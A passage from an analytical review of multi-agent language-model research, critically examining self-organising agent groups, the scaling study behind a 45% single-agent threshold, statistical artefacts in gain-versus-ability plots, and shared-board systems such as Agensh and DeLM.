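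The two protocols also used different numbers of tokens. With DeepSeek, Coordinator scored 0.026 quality points per thousand tokens. If that figure covers the same L3 tasks, the group used about 28,000 tokens under Coordinator and 47,000 under Sequential, so Sequential used two-thirds more tokens for 12% higher quality. The judge may also have given longer solutions higher scores, but Dochkina doesn't report how long the solutions were.

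Dochkina takes Claude's rise from 0.689 in the structured topologies to 0.875 under Sequential as a sign that strong models benefit from freedom. DeepSeek's score, however, fell from 0.978 to 0.829. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, scored 0.948 on L3 tasks in groups of 32 and 64, higher than Claude's best result with the same judge. These runs differ in group size and probably in other ways, so they don't show that the freedom to choose roles caused either Claude's rise or DeepSeek's fall.

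No run used a single agent, so it is also unknown whether any of these groups beats one model working alone. Pappu and colleagues tested teams that discussed freely on five benchmarks, and those teams fell short of their best member by 6% to 41%.

### A capability threshold based on two models

Dochkina argues that self-organisation helps only models above a certain capability level, and that weaker models need assigned roles. The evidence is a test with eight agents that compared freely chosen roles with fixed ones.

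| Model | Free choice of role | Fixed roles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.594 | 0.574 |
| GLM-5 | 0.519 | 0.574 |

Self-chosen roles raised Claude's score by 0.02, about a third of a point on the 16-point scale, and lowered GLM-5's by 0.055, nearly one point. The two models have identical fixed-role scores, which may be a coincidence or may mean that they share one baseline. Dochkina does not report the number of runs or a significance test for this comparison.

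Small gains of this kind can disappear when an experiment is repeated. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) describes a difference between protocols that was significant with one random seed (p = 0.012) but not when results from a second seed were pooled with the first (p = 0.32). The researchers withdrew the finding.

Even taken at face value, results from two models are not enough to locate a threshold. GLM-5 also appears on both sides of it. Dochkina counts it among the strong models in the 16-agent comparison, where it scored 12% higher when it chose its own roles under Sequential than when a coordinator assigned them. If free choice of role hurts GLM-5 but Sequential helps it, the improvement probably comes from reading the earlier agents' work.

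Dochkina names three abilities a model needs: judging its own competence, reasoning in many steps and following instructions precisely. She measures only the first, by how often agents decline to take part. Claude agents abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%. Yet Dochkina writes that models below the threshold abstain too much, which does not fit GLM-5's low rate.

### Invented roles, abstentions and flat hierarchies

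Agents in the experiment made up a new role almost every time. Eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, and 64 agents produced 5,010. In one set of ten L3 tasks, 16 Claude agents under Sequential used 115 different names. Dochkina concludes that giving agents fixed roles copies a limitation of human workers, who need time to retrain.

Counting role names exaggerates the variety, because "security architect" and "zero-trust design lead" count as two roles even if the agents do the same work. Dochkina didn't measure whether the work differed.

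The share of unique role names rose from 75% with 4 agents to 91% with 64. In a separate experiment, where agents built up lasting skill profiles, an index of role stability rose from 0.750 to 0.906 over the same group sizes. The same two values thus appear as evidence both that agents keep changing roles and that they settle into them, which also raises doubts about the results.

Under Sequential, agents could also decide that they had nothing to add. According to the paper's text, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing in a representative experiment (63%) withdrew by choice, but one of its figures gives the voluntary share as 38%. Either way, some agents did not withdraw voluntarily, and Dochkina does not explain what kept them out, since nobody can exclude an agent under Sequential. Under Coordinator, all 60 idle agents were following the coordinator's instructions.

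Dochkina calls voluntary abstention a sign of maturity and links it to higher quality. But the evidence for this link is a comparison of average scores for Sequential (0.875) and Coordinator (0.767). Because the two also differ in other ways, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to abstention.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents know when not to act. Models chose correctly in 80.6% of the cases that called for action but only 59.1% of those that called for holding back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. The benchmark does not test whether an agent can tell that its teammates have already covered everything, an ability that Sequential requires.

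The third emergent property is a shallow hierarchy. Dochkina measures its depth as the longest chain of agents that depend on one another, and reports an increase from 1.0 with 4 agents to 2.0 with 64. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average depth was 1.22 on L1 tasks, 1.06 on L2, 1.30 on L3 and 1.56 on L4. Dochkina interprets this as groups forming deeper hierarchies for harder tasks, but the differences are small and L2 breaks the pattern. The measure fits Sequential poorly, since an agent that reads all the earlier work could depend on every agent before it.

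### From 64 to 256 agents

Dochkina claims that the system scales to 256 agents without losing quality and that its cost grows more slowly than the number of agents. The evidence comes from two sets of runs with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Roles | Agents | Quality | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 | 0.954 | 3,164 | 14.5 |
| Fixed | 64 | 0.949 | 3,537 | 14.8 |
| Self-chosen | 64 | 0.964 | – | 10.9 |
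| Self-chosen | 256 | 0.967 | – | 13.0 |

The fixed-role runs don't test self-organisation. In the 6,000 runs with self-chosen roles, quality did not differ significantly across groups of 64, 96, 128 and 256 agents (p = 0.61). But all of these runs used L1 tasks, the easiest level, on which scores were already near the maximum of 1. In groups of 256, about 45% of agents were idle, which left about 140 working on tasks with three to five steps.

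Adding agents apparently did not make the answers worse, but this does not show whether 256 agents can divide up work that needs that many. L4 tasks would be a better test, because groups of 32 and 64 agents scored only 0.614 on them, but Dochkina reports no runs with 256 agents at that level.

The cost claim conflicts with another figure in the paper. When advising developers to invest in better models instead of more agents, Dochkina says that going from 64 to 256 agents multiplies the cost by 4.6. The number of agents only quadruples, so the cost per agent rises by 15%.

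The claim of slower growth rests on the fixed-role runs, in which tokens rose by only 11.8% from 8 to 64 agents. That is 373 extra tokens for 56 extra agents, or fewer than seven each, which is too few for an agent to read a task description. In the Sequential test, 16 Claude agents used about 2,300 tokens each. The fixed-role count may therefore cover only some of the agents, or average over calls, but Dochkina defines it only as "token consumption".

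The running times suggest that the 256-agent runs did not use Sequential. Each agent in Sequential waits for the one before it, so quadrupling the number of agents should roughly quadruple the running time, but it rose by only 19%. Dochkina describes these runs as self-organised without naming a protocol. The largest group explicitly reported as using Sequential, the winning protocol, had 16 agents.

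If each agent took 20 seconds, a Sequential group of 16 would finish in just over five minutes and one of 256 in 85 minutes. The reading load also grows with group size. If each agent produced 500 tokens of work, the last of 256 agents would read 127,500 tokens, as much as the coordinator of a group that size, so Sequential moves the coordinator's bottleneck to the last agent.

To shorten the wait, Dochkina proposes running agents in batches, with each batch reading the work of all earlier ones. Batches of 16 would cut the 85 minutes to about five. But agents within a batch would have to choose their roles at the same time, as in Shared, and might duplicate each other again.

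### Removing agents

Dochkina tested the resilience of 32-agent groups by removing a random agent, removing a hub, or giving a quarter of the agents a different model. In each case, quality recovered within one iteration.

These groups used structured coordination models on an all-to-all graph, where every agent has the same number of links. There is therefore no hub to remove, and the second test is effectively the same as the first. Losing one of 32 agents is also a small disruption when the other 31 can still reach each other. A chain would be more fragile, but Dochkina reports no removal results for the chains included in the first series.

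The experiment presents a new task at each time step, so an iteration appears to be one task. If so, recovery within one iteration would mean that the next task went well, not that the group saved the task during which the agent disappeared.

Dochkina also claims that larger groups recover faster, citing values that rise from 0.7 to 3.0 with group size. She calls this measure both "adaptation time" and "adaptation speed" in the same sentence. If the values are times, larger groups recovered more slowly.

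The four protocols' resilience scores range from 0.580 for Broadcast to 0.829 for Sequential, with Coordinator at 0.774. Dochkina does not explain how these scores were calculated. The paper also describes no test in which the coordinator fails, although one argument against using a coordinator is that it is a single point of failure. The remaining agents all worked normally, whereas other researchers have tested groups in which some members keep running but give wrong answers.

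## Five designs on equal budgets across six benchmarks

Dochkina's comparison had no single-agent baseline. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with four kinds of team on the same tasks, using the same prompts and tools and roughly the same compute.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* first came out in December 2025 and covered nine models, five designs and four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. The version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026 adds two programming benchmarks, bringing the total to 260. The nine original models are GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 from OpenAI; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. All three companies have since released stronger models, which affects how to read the results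 because the main finding is that teams help less as the single agent gets better.

### What "decentralised" means in this experiment

- The single agent works alone, for up to ten steps.
- In the independent team, three agents work without communicating, and the system combines their answers at the end.
- In the centralised team, a coordinator directs three workers for up to five rounds. Each worker takes up to three steps per round and reports only to the coordinator.
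- In the decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds, with up to three steps each per round, and every agent reads what the others wrote.
- The hybrid team has a coordinator, and its workers can also exchange a limited number of messages directly.

The decentralised team therefore consists of three agents that debate all-to-all over a fixed graph. No agent in any of the five designs chooses its partners, so the experiment compares a coordinator with a fixed graph and does not test self-organisation.

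The teams are also too small to show how the designs differ in communication. A coordinator with three workers needs six messages per round, the same number as three agents in all-to-all debate.

### Mean scores and unequal budgets

| Design | Mean success | Turns per task | Overhead | Tokens relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 7.2 | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 0.370 | 11.4 | 58% | 1.3 |
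| Decentralised | 0.477 | 26.1 | 263% | 2.9 |
| Centralised | 0.463 | 27.7 | 285% | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 44.3 | 515% | 4.8 |

Overhead is the number of extra turns a design takes, as a percentage of the single agent's turns. For the debate, it is (26.1 − 7.2)/7.2 = 263%. The last column shows each design's relative token use, which is its mean success divided by Kim and colleagues' figure for its successes per 1,000 tokens.

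The debate beat the single agent by 1.1 points. The gap between the centralised and hybrid teams is the same size, and Kim and colleagues found it statistically insignificant (p = 0.54). The reported means do not cover all six benchmarks. They stayed the same when the study grew from four benchmarks to six, and the single agent's scores on the original four average exactly the reported 0.466. The debate's scores on those four average 0.488, not the reported 0.477, so the size of its lead may also be partly an arithmetic error.

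The budgets were only loosely equal. Kim and colleagues matched the average number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, and say they also matched the maximum number of steps. But under the limits above, a debate can take 27 steps and a coordinator's workers 45 in total, compared with ten for the single agent. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the study describes no enforced per-task token limit. These loose limits favour the teams, so their losses in this experiment are more convincing than their gains.

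### How the task decides

Results vary greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the single agent's success rate and each team's percentage change relative to it. For example, +80.8% for the centralised team on finance means that it scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for the single agent. The figures for the two programming benchmarks are averages over the nine models with published results.

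| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web browsing) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | – |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.4% | −41.4% | −39.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% | −2% |
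| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −23% | −6% | −15% |

**Finance.** The questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes and split easily. One agent can look up a company's revenue, another its costs and a third its competitors, all at the same time, and a coordinator can then combine the results. Even the independent team, whose agents exchanged no messages, scored 57% higher than the single agent, a gain of about 20 points. Adding a coordinator gained eight more. Most of the improvement therefore came from using three agents, though some of it may have come from the extra steps, if ten were too few for one agent to finish.

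**Web browsing.** Agents have to find a fact by combining evidence from several websites. Several agents can follow different leads at once, but the work divides only partly because each clue determines where to look next. Agents also can't easily check each other's findings without repeating the search. Kim and colleagues found that messages on this benchmark contained little validated information. The debate gained three points and the centralised team almost none. The independent team did much worse than one agent, presumably because nobody could discard a bad lead before the system merged the answers.

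**Planning.** In PlanCraft, an agent has to craft a target Minecraft item from a given inventory. All four teams did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Every action changes the inventory and so changes which actions are possible next. A wooden pickaxe, for example, takes three planks and two sticks, and making the sticks takes two more planks. Five planks are exactly enough, so the plan fails if one team member plans the sticks while another spends a plank on something else. Splitting such a task gains nothing, because no part can start before the previous one has finished, and every message uses tokens that an agent needs to track the inventory.

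**Software engineering.** In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a real bug report and must change the code so the project's tests pass. Several agents can search the code in parallel, but the repair is usually one change whose parts have to fit together, and an agent that writes it from a teammate's summary may miss details it would have seen in the files. The three teams that communicated scored one to three points lower than a single agent, and the independent team scored eight points lower. With 20 tasks per model, the small gaps could be due to chance.

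On Workbench, agents carry out short sequences of operations in office software, such as scheduling a meeting. The single agent did well at these, and every team with communication scored within four points of it.

Kim and colleagues tried to express task structure as a complexity score from 0 to 1, with a threshold at about 0.40 above which teams stop helping. The score does not separate the two most extreme cases, Finance Agent (0.407), where teams gained up to 81%, and PlanCraft (0.419), where they lost up to 70%. Teams also lost on SWE-bench Verified, although its score of 0.255 should favour them. The score is also partly circular, since one of its three components is how much teams had lost on the benchmark. The results are explained much better by whether the parts of a task depend on each other, which the study describes in words but does not measure separately.

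The study also reports that using a team hurts performance more on tasks with many tools, but the evidence for this is mixed too. On Workbench, which has 16 tools, the centralised team scored less than one point below the single agent. On Terminal-Bench, which has two, it averaged 26.7%, about eight points below the single agent.

### Where the 45% threshold comes from

The published paper is best known for finding that teams tend to improve performance when a single agent's success rate is below about 45% and to reduce it when the rate is higher.

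The threshold comes from a regression that predicts a system's score from 19 quantities, including the number of agents and the single agent's score on the same benchmark. All of them are standardised, meaning that each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If z is the single agent's standardised score, the predicted effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236z

This is positive for weak single agents and negative for strong ones. It is +0.276 when the single agent's success rate is one standard deviation below average and −0.196 when it is one above. It reaches zero at z = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, a success rate of about 45%.

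Kim and colleagues checked the regression in two ways. Some of the 19 predictors will look significant by luck, so one check requires stronger evidence for each. The other accounts for the 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks, where results on the same benchmark resemble each other. A p-value below 0.05 passes.

| Term in the regression | Uncorrected p | Corrected for 19 tests | Allowing for six benchmarks |
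|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent's score | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Single agent's score × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.205 |
| Error amplification × single agent's score | 0.022 | fails | 0.030 |

Only the first term passes both checks. By itself, it means only that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher, as one would expect if some benchmarks are easier than others. Kim and colleagues take it as confirmation that gains shrink as the single agent improves, but that conclusion depends on the second term, which fails both checks. The published abstract is worded more cautiously than the preprint and describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

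The study also tested the 45% rule on the two programming benchmarks. In 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. The one clear miss in the published results is on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5 solved 65% of tasks alone and 70% in the debate.

This test favours the rule, because a developer has to choose a design before seeing the results and cannot count on picking the best of four. The published results include nine pairs in which the single agent scored below 45%. In each of the nine, at least one team beat it, but the centralised team did so in only five, as did the debate team. In four of the nine, the best team was the independent one, whose agents do not communicate, so coordination cannot explain the gain. On Terminal-Bench the single agent averaged 34%, well below the threshold, yet all three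 teams that communicated averaged less, and the independent team was less than one point ahead. Each pair also rests on just 20 tasks, so one task changes a score by five points, and the typical margin of error is about 20 points either way.

### A slope that appears by construction

Yang and Shi identify a further problem with any analysis that plots a team's gain against the single agent's score. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's, so the same measurement appears on both axes. If a single agent gets unlucky tasks and scores too low, the gain comes out too high, and vice versa. This produces a downward slope even if teams help every agent equally.

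They prove that the measured slope tends towards

λβ − (1 − λ), where λ = σ_p²/(σ_p² + σ_e²)

Here β is the true effect of the single agent's ability on the gain, σ_p² is the variance of true ability across the systems tested, and σ_e² is the variance due to chance in measuring it. As an invented example, suppose the true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 tasks per measurement and a success rate near 50%, chance adds a standard deviation of about 11 points. Then λ = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0125) = 0.76. Even if β is zero, the measured slope is −0.24, so a team's gain appears to fall by 2.4 points for each extra ten points of single-agent score.

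Kim and colleagues' regression predicts scores, not gains, so the formula does not apply to it directly. The formula does apply to model-by-model comparisons of single agents with teams, and to the 16-pair check, where one unlucky run can both push a model below 45% and produce a gain. Measuring ability on different tasks from those used to measure the gain fixes this.

Yang and Shi did this in their own experiment, which tests the rule on customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. Either one agent handles the whole conversation, or a team does, in which an orchestrator talks to the customer, a second agent operates the database and a third checks company policy. They ran six models in about 7,950 conversations and capped the team's tokens at four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's use per conversation.

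The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and setting that met Yang and Shi's technical checks, and tied in the last. The average loss was 28 points over the 12 combinations in their main analysis. The rule predicted the direction correctly in ten of the 12 clear cases, but all ten were above 45%, where always predicting a win for the single agent would also have been right. In the two cases clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team should help, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, one of those losses became a tie, at 5.5 times the single agent's typical token use, and the other shrank to ten points.

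Their team had a serious handicap, however, because the orchestrator wrote instructions for the database without seeing the definitions of the database tools. When told to change a record, the database agent did exactly what the order said only a quarter of the time. A fix raised this to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the main experiment with it. Conversations that ran out of tokens also account for about three-quarters of the loss. The result is good evidence that a team won't necessarily help when a single agent is weak, but we can't infer much from it about how well a better-built team would do. The experiment was inconclusive about the slope. The estimate was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68.

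A low score can come from a hard task or a weak model, and the 45% rule does not distinguish between them. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that models with seven or eight billion parameters consistently failed to benefit from additional agents. None of them met the paper's condition for a "sufficiently driven" system, which is that at least two different team sizes score no worse than one agent. SelfOrg's largest gains, however, came with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks or the way the groups used their messages may explain the difference, but either way a weak model is not enough to predict a gain.

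A January 2026 summary of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* on Google's research site argued that smarter models accelerate the need for multi-agent systems, provided that the architecture is right. The title of the journal version suggests the opposite, which fits the numbers better. On SWE-bench Verified, the centralised team raised GPT-5 nano's score from 5% to 35% and GPT-5 mini's from 40% to 50%, but lowered GPT-5's from 65% to 60%.

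### Two ways of counting errors

The first version of the study also became known for the claim that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits the amplification to 4.4 times. The factor was 7.8 for debate and 5.1 for the hybrid team. These figures support the common argument that coordinators are needed to check work before it goes out.

The factors are trace-level figures, which come from an analysis of the text that the agents produced while working. They cannot refer to failed tasks, because a single agent failed 53% of the time and that rate could not double. The published version separates them from a task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at only 1.1 to 1.3. The mean scores give a ratio of (1 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.466) = 1.18 for the independent team and about 1.0 for the other three.

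Neither measure predicts a system's score by itself in the regression. The preprint reported that error amplification does more damage on tasks with more tools (p = 0.007), but the effect was no longer significant when the study grew to six benchmarks (p = 0.33). A link between amplification and the single agent's score remains, though it passes only the check for clustering and not the one for multiple tests. If this link is real, amplification does the most damage where the single agent is already good.

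Even without the large factors, there is an argument for having agents check each other's work. Kim and colleagues found that teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and up to 31.4% fewer on the finance questions. Agents working alone forgot information they had already established in 16–25% of cases, against 8.3% for the centralised team and 11.2% for the debate. The debate, in which agents check each other without a coordinator, therefore got much of the same benefit. Communication also caused new failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, in 1.8% of cases in the centralised team, 3.2% in the debate and 12.4% in the hybrid team, which has the most complicated rules.

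### A formula for turns, and how far it reaches

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns that a system takes with n agents:

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724

For three agents, 2.72 × 3.5^1.724 gives about 23.6 turns. Because the exponent is larger than 1, turns grow faster than the number of agents. If the team has to share the experiment's 4,800 reasoning tokens, the tokens available per turn fall quickly as agents are added.

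| Agents | Turns by the formula | Tokens per turn from 4,800 | Most turns the debate's rules allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.6 | 204 | 27 |
| 6 | 68.6 | 70 | 54 |
| 10 | 156.7 | 31 | 90 |

Thirty-one tokens is about one sentence. Kim and colleagues conclude from this that, under a fixed budget, each agent's reasoning becomes too thin with more than three or four agents.

However, the values for six and ten agents are extrapolations, because the curve is fitted to the average turn counts of the five designs, and none of those teams had more than four agents. The fit is excellent (R² = 0.974), but it rests on only a handful of averages. At three agents, the measured counts ranged from 11.4 for the independent team to 26.1 for the debate, so the communication rules mattered at least as much as the number of agents.

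The debate's rules also lead to a different forecast. Three agents taking three steps in each of three rounds have at most 27 turns, almost exactly the number the debate used. Under the same rules, ten agents could take at most 90 turns, and the number of turns would grow in proportion to the group's size. The formula gives no basis for predicting turns in groups of hundreds of agents that coordinate through a shared board.

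Tests with larger teams do not show a sharp limit at four either. Kim and colleagues ran teams of three, five, seven and nine agents with two Gemini models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weaker model, scores rose up to seven agents and then fell. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the debate team peaked at a smaller size, and the centralised team gained little beyond five agents. This fits the idea that stronger models stop benefiting from extra agents sooner, but two models from one company are limited evidence.

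### Strong workers, weak coordinators

A smaller experiment on the web-browsing benchmark bears on whether the coordinator is the weak point of a centralised design. For each of the three companies' models, Kim and colleagues compared a strong coordinator directing weak workers with a weak coordinator directing strong ones.

| Models | Strong coordinator, weak workers | Weak coordinator, strong workers |
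|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

The team with strong workers did better each time, by two to five points. The differences are small, but they suggest that on this task it matters more who does the searching than who hands out the work. If so, replacing the coordinator with self-chosen roles may help only a little, and the quality of each member would still be the main limit on performance.

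The seven centralised teams that mixed models scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. In debates, mixed teams scored two points higher, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger member.

### Choosing a design in advance

The regression is meant to help developers choose the best design from the properties of their task and model. On configurations left out of the fit, it picked the best of the five designs 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a rule based only on the model's general ability.

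The regression predicts the scores themselves only modestly well. It explains 37.3% of the variation in configurations left out of the fit (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), or 41.3% with a better measure of each model's ability as an agent. The first version, with four benchmarks, reached 51.3%, so the fit got worse when the study became more varied. The 87% also applies only to new configurations on benchmarks included in the fit. Kim and colleagues found it hard to predict scores on a benchmark left out entirely, so they describe the tool as one for choosing designs within a domain.

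They also tested the equation on three models released after the original nine: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On web browsing, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each model, at 56%. The hybrid teams scored 39%, 44% and 40%, while the best team for each model scored 48%, 50% and 48%. A developer who followed the prediction would have picked the wrong design all three times and scored six to nine points below the best team.

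The 45% rule did better on the same data. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and gained three points from the best team, whereas the two Gemini models scored 36% and 34% alone and gained 14 points each. All three models had the same score on a general ability index, so the single agent's result on the task was a better guide to how much a team would help. Getting that result only requires running one agent on a sample of the work before building a team.

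Kim and colleagues leave open whether larger groups would specialise or form hierarchies by themselves, or whether communication overhead would outweigh any benefit. They could not test this with designs that fixed who talks to whom. In all-to-all debate, each new agent adds to what every other agent has to read, so specialisation could reduce an agent's load only if agents were at least free to ignore some of the others.

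## Agensh: up to 1,024 agents working from a shared board

The largest team that Kim and colleagues tested had nine agents, and none of their designs let agents choose their own work. Agensh runs up to 1,024 agents on one programming job without a coordinator. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, tests the system on the five hardest tasks in ProgramBench. In each task, agents get a compiled program that they can run but not read, and have six hours without internet access to write new code that behaves the same way. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes. The largest group worked on pandoc, which converts documents between formats such as Markdown and HTML.

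### From a claim to a merge

Every worker runs the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and receives the same prompt apart from its ID number. The workers share three services:

- A Git server holds the code. Each worker edits a private copy and merges finished changes into a common main branch.
- A chat server carries announcements to the whole group and direct messages between two workers.
- A shared board holds short notes of five kinds: observed behaviour, confirmed facts, failed ideas, claims to a piece of work, and summaries of finished changes. Most notes have a limit of 100 characters, and a worker can attach longer details for others to open.

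Suppose that worker 412 decides to work on pandoc's footnotes. In this invented example, the work goes as follows:

1. It reads the board, runs the original program on documents with footnotes, and finds that the group's version does not handle them.
2. It posts a claim. The claim is an announcement and not a lock, so worker 87 can claim the same job a minute later. The two settle the clash by direct message, which reaches a worker in the middle of its current turn, and worker 87 takes citations.
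3. It writes the code, and posts a fact about how the original program numbers repeated footnotes.
4. It runs both programs on the same inputs and corrects any differences.
5. It merges the change into the main branch. If another worker has altered the same lines, it adds the latest main branch to its own copy, tests again and retries. It then posts a summary and looks for its next job.

Workers do all this at their own pace, without rounds, but a program prompts any worker that has been idle for ten minutes. Forty-five minutes before the end, it also tells all workers to stop starting new features.

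The prompt does not require code review, but workers began reviewing code on their own, and their arrangements became more elaborate in larger groups. In a 32-agent run, several workers approved a change and then withdrew their approval when another worker found a counterexample. With 128 agents, workers picked reviewers with relevant experience and later returned to them. With 1,024, several workers specialised as integrators, who merge other workers' changes. A worker would message several integrators, choose the first that gave a valid reply, cancel the other requests and only then hand over its code.

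This shows self-organisation in the division of labour and in some of the links between workers. But the evidence is examples from the logs, and Zhan and colleagues do not report how often workers chose reviewers this way or whether it improved the code.

### What each doubling added

| Agents | Pandoc, tests passed | Average over five programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.89% | 19.31% |
| 8 | – | 20.68% |
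| 32 | – | 26.52% |
| 128 | 50.94% | 28.78% |
| 1,024 | 55.06% | – |

On pandoc, the score rose by 17.05 percentage points (a relative gain of 50%) from 1 to 128 agents and by 4.12 points (8%) from 128 to 1,024. Each doubling added about 2.4 points on average up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that. The gain per extra agent fell much further, from 0.13 points to 0.005.

The average over the five programs rose by about 0.5 points with each doubling from 1 to 8 agents, 2.9 points from 8 to 32, and 1.1 points from 32 to 128.

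Larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, the 128-agent group had passed 30% of the tests by 30 minutes, when only about 60 of its agents had started. The 32-agent group passed that level at 60 minutes and the 8-agent group at 90 minutes, while the single agent did not reach it within two hours.

The single agent is the only baseline. Zhan and colleagues did not run the same workers under a coordinator or on a fixed graph, so the curve does not show that removing the coordinator helped. They gave every system six hours, but not the same compute, and report no token counts or costs. One worker starts every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that. By that schedule, the group of 128 used roughly 700 agent-hours and the group of 1,024 roughly 4,800, against 6 for the single agent.

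The schedule also explains part of the flattening. The last of the 1,024 workers starts an hour and three-quarters into the run and has three and a half hours before the order to stop adding new features. Pandoc is the smallest of the five programs, with about 104,000 lines of original code against 2.8 million for PHP, so it may offer less work for many agents to do in parallel. The amount each worker has to read may also contribute.

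### Everyone reads what the coordinator used to read

When a worker posts a note, Agensh delivers it to every other worker with the result of each recipient's next call to a shared service. If each of 1,024 workers posts one note, the system makes 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 deliveries, the same n(n − 1) as in all-to-all debate. The topology for notes is fully connected, but workers choose their own links when they send direct messages, pick reviewers or build on someone's code.

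In the table, each worker posts one note of 25 tokens every ten minutes. Both numbers are invented.

| Workers | Notes each worker receives per hour | Tokens per hour | Time covered by the latest 2,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42 | 1,050 | The whole run |
| 128 | 762 | 19,050 | 2.6 hours |
| 1,024 | 6,138 | 153,450 | 20 minutes |

At this rate, the notes alone would fill an Agensh worker's 272,000-token context in under two hours. A worker that reads the board directly gets only the latest 2,000 notes and must search for older ones by keyword. If someone recorded a failed idea an hour ago, a worker that searches for the wrong word may try it again. Agensh also adds to the flow of notes by reminding workers to post useful findings whenever they finish a turn without posting.

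A shared board thus shifts the work of reading everyone's reports from one agent to all of them. Zhu and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains in Agensh to this extra reading. That is plausible, but nobody measured how much of their time the workers spent on it.

### Small groups against coordinators

Agensh adapted its board from DeLM (Decentralized Language Models), whose designers did compare it with systems that use a coordinator. DeLM, described by Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, combines a shared record of findings with a task queue. Only the first agent to claim a job gets it, and no agent can hold two unfinished jobs. The first agent to start briefly acts as a coordinator, dividing up the work and posting the parts for the others. After that, any agent can add or claim jobs.

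Agents record each finding with its scope and evidence, and can attach files for others to copy. In the current version, no one checks findings before they appear in the record, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as verified. An agent that discovers a mistake adds a note about it, and every agent must deal with the mistakes that affect its work before it submits. When an agent reads the record, it sees only what is new since it last looked.

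Mao and colleagues tested groups of two and four agents on ten long tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering). The single agents were OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5. The central coordinators were the subagent features of these two products and AOrchestra, a research system whose main agent creates workers as needed. The cost column shows averages over the four combinations of model and benchmark.

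| System | Terminal-Bench, Astra | Terminal-Bench, Opus | DeepSWE, Astra | DeepSWE, Opus | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.7% | 81.7% | 88.3% | 71.7% | $12.68 |
| Product's own subagents | 71.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 50.0% | $25.37 |
| AOrchestra | 70.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | $14.75 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 88.3% | $15.14 |
| DeLM, four agents | 81.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 90.8% | $27.31 |

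Two DeLM agents beat AOrchestra by 15 points on average at almost the same cost. They also finished 1.25 to 2 times as fast as a single agent. Each DeLM agent submits its own complete solution, and the scores average all submissions, so the lead doesn't come from picking the best one.

The coordinators lost time waiting. On one Terminal-Bench task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents, while DeLM agents spent 2% of theirs and finished 5.5 times as fast. But some of the coordinators' losses come from product limits. Claude Code stops subagents after ten minutes of continuous waiting, which contributed to its 50% score on DeepSWE, where many failed runs ended with no code.

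Mao and colleagues chose tasks on which Codex had taken a long time, which favours parallel work. With ten tasks per benchmark and three runs each, the standard deviations reach 13 points. The removal tests suggest that the shared record matters more for speed than for accuracy. When they removed any one mechanism, such as early sharing of results or the display of who is doing what, two agents worked at about the speed of one, but accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points. By comparison, DeLM's lead over a single agent on the same benchmark was 12 to 13 points.

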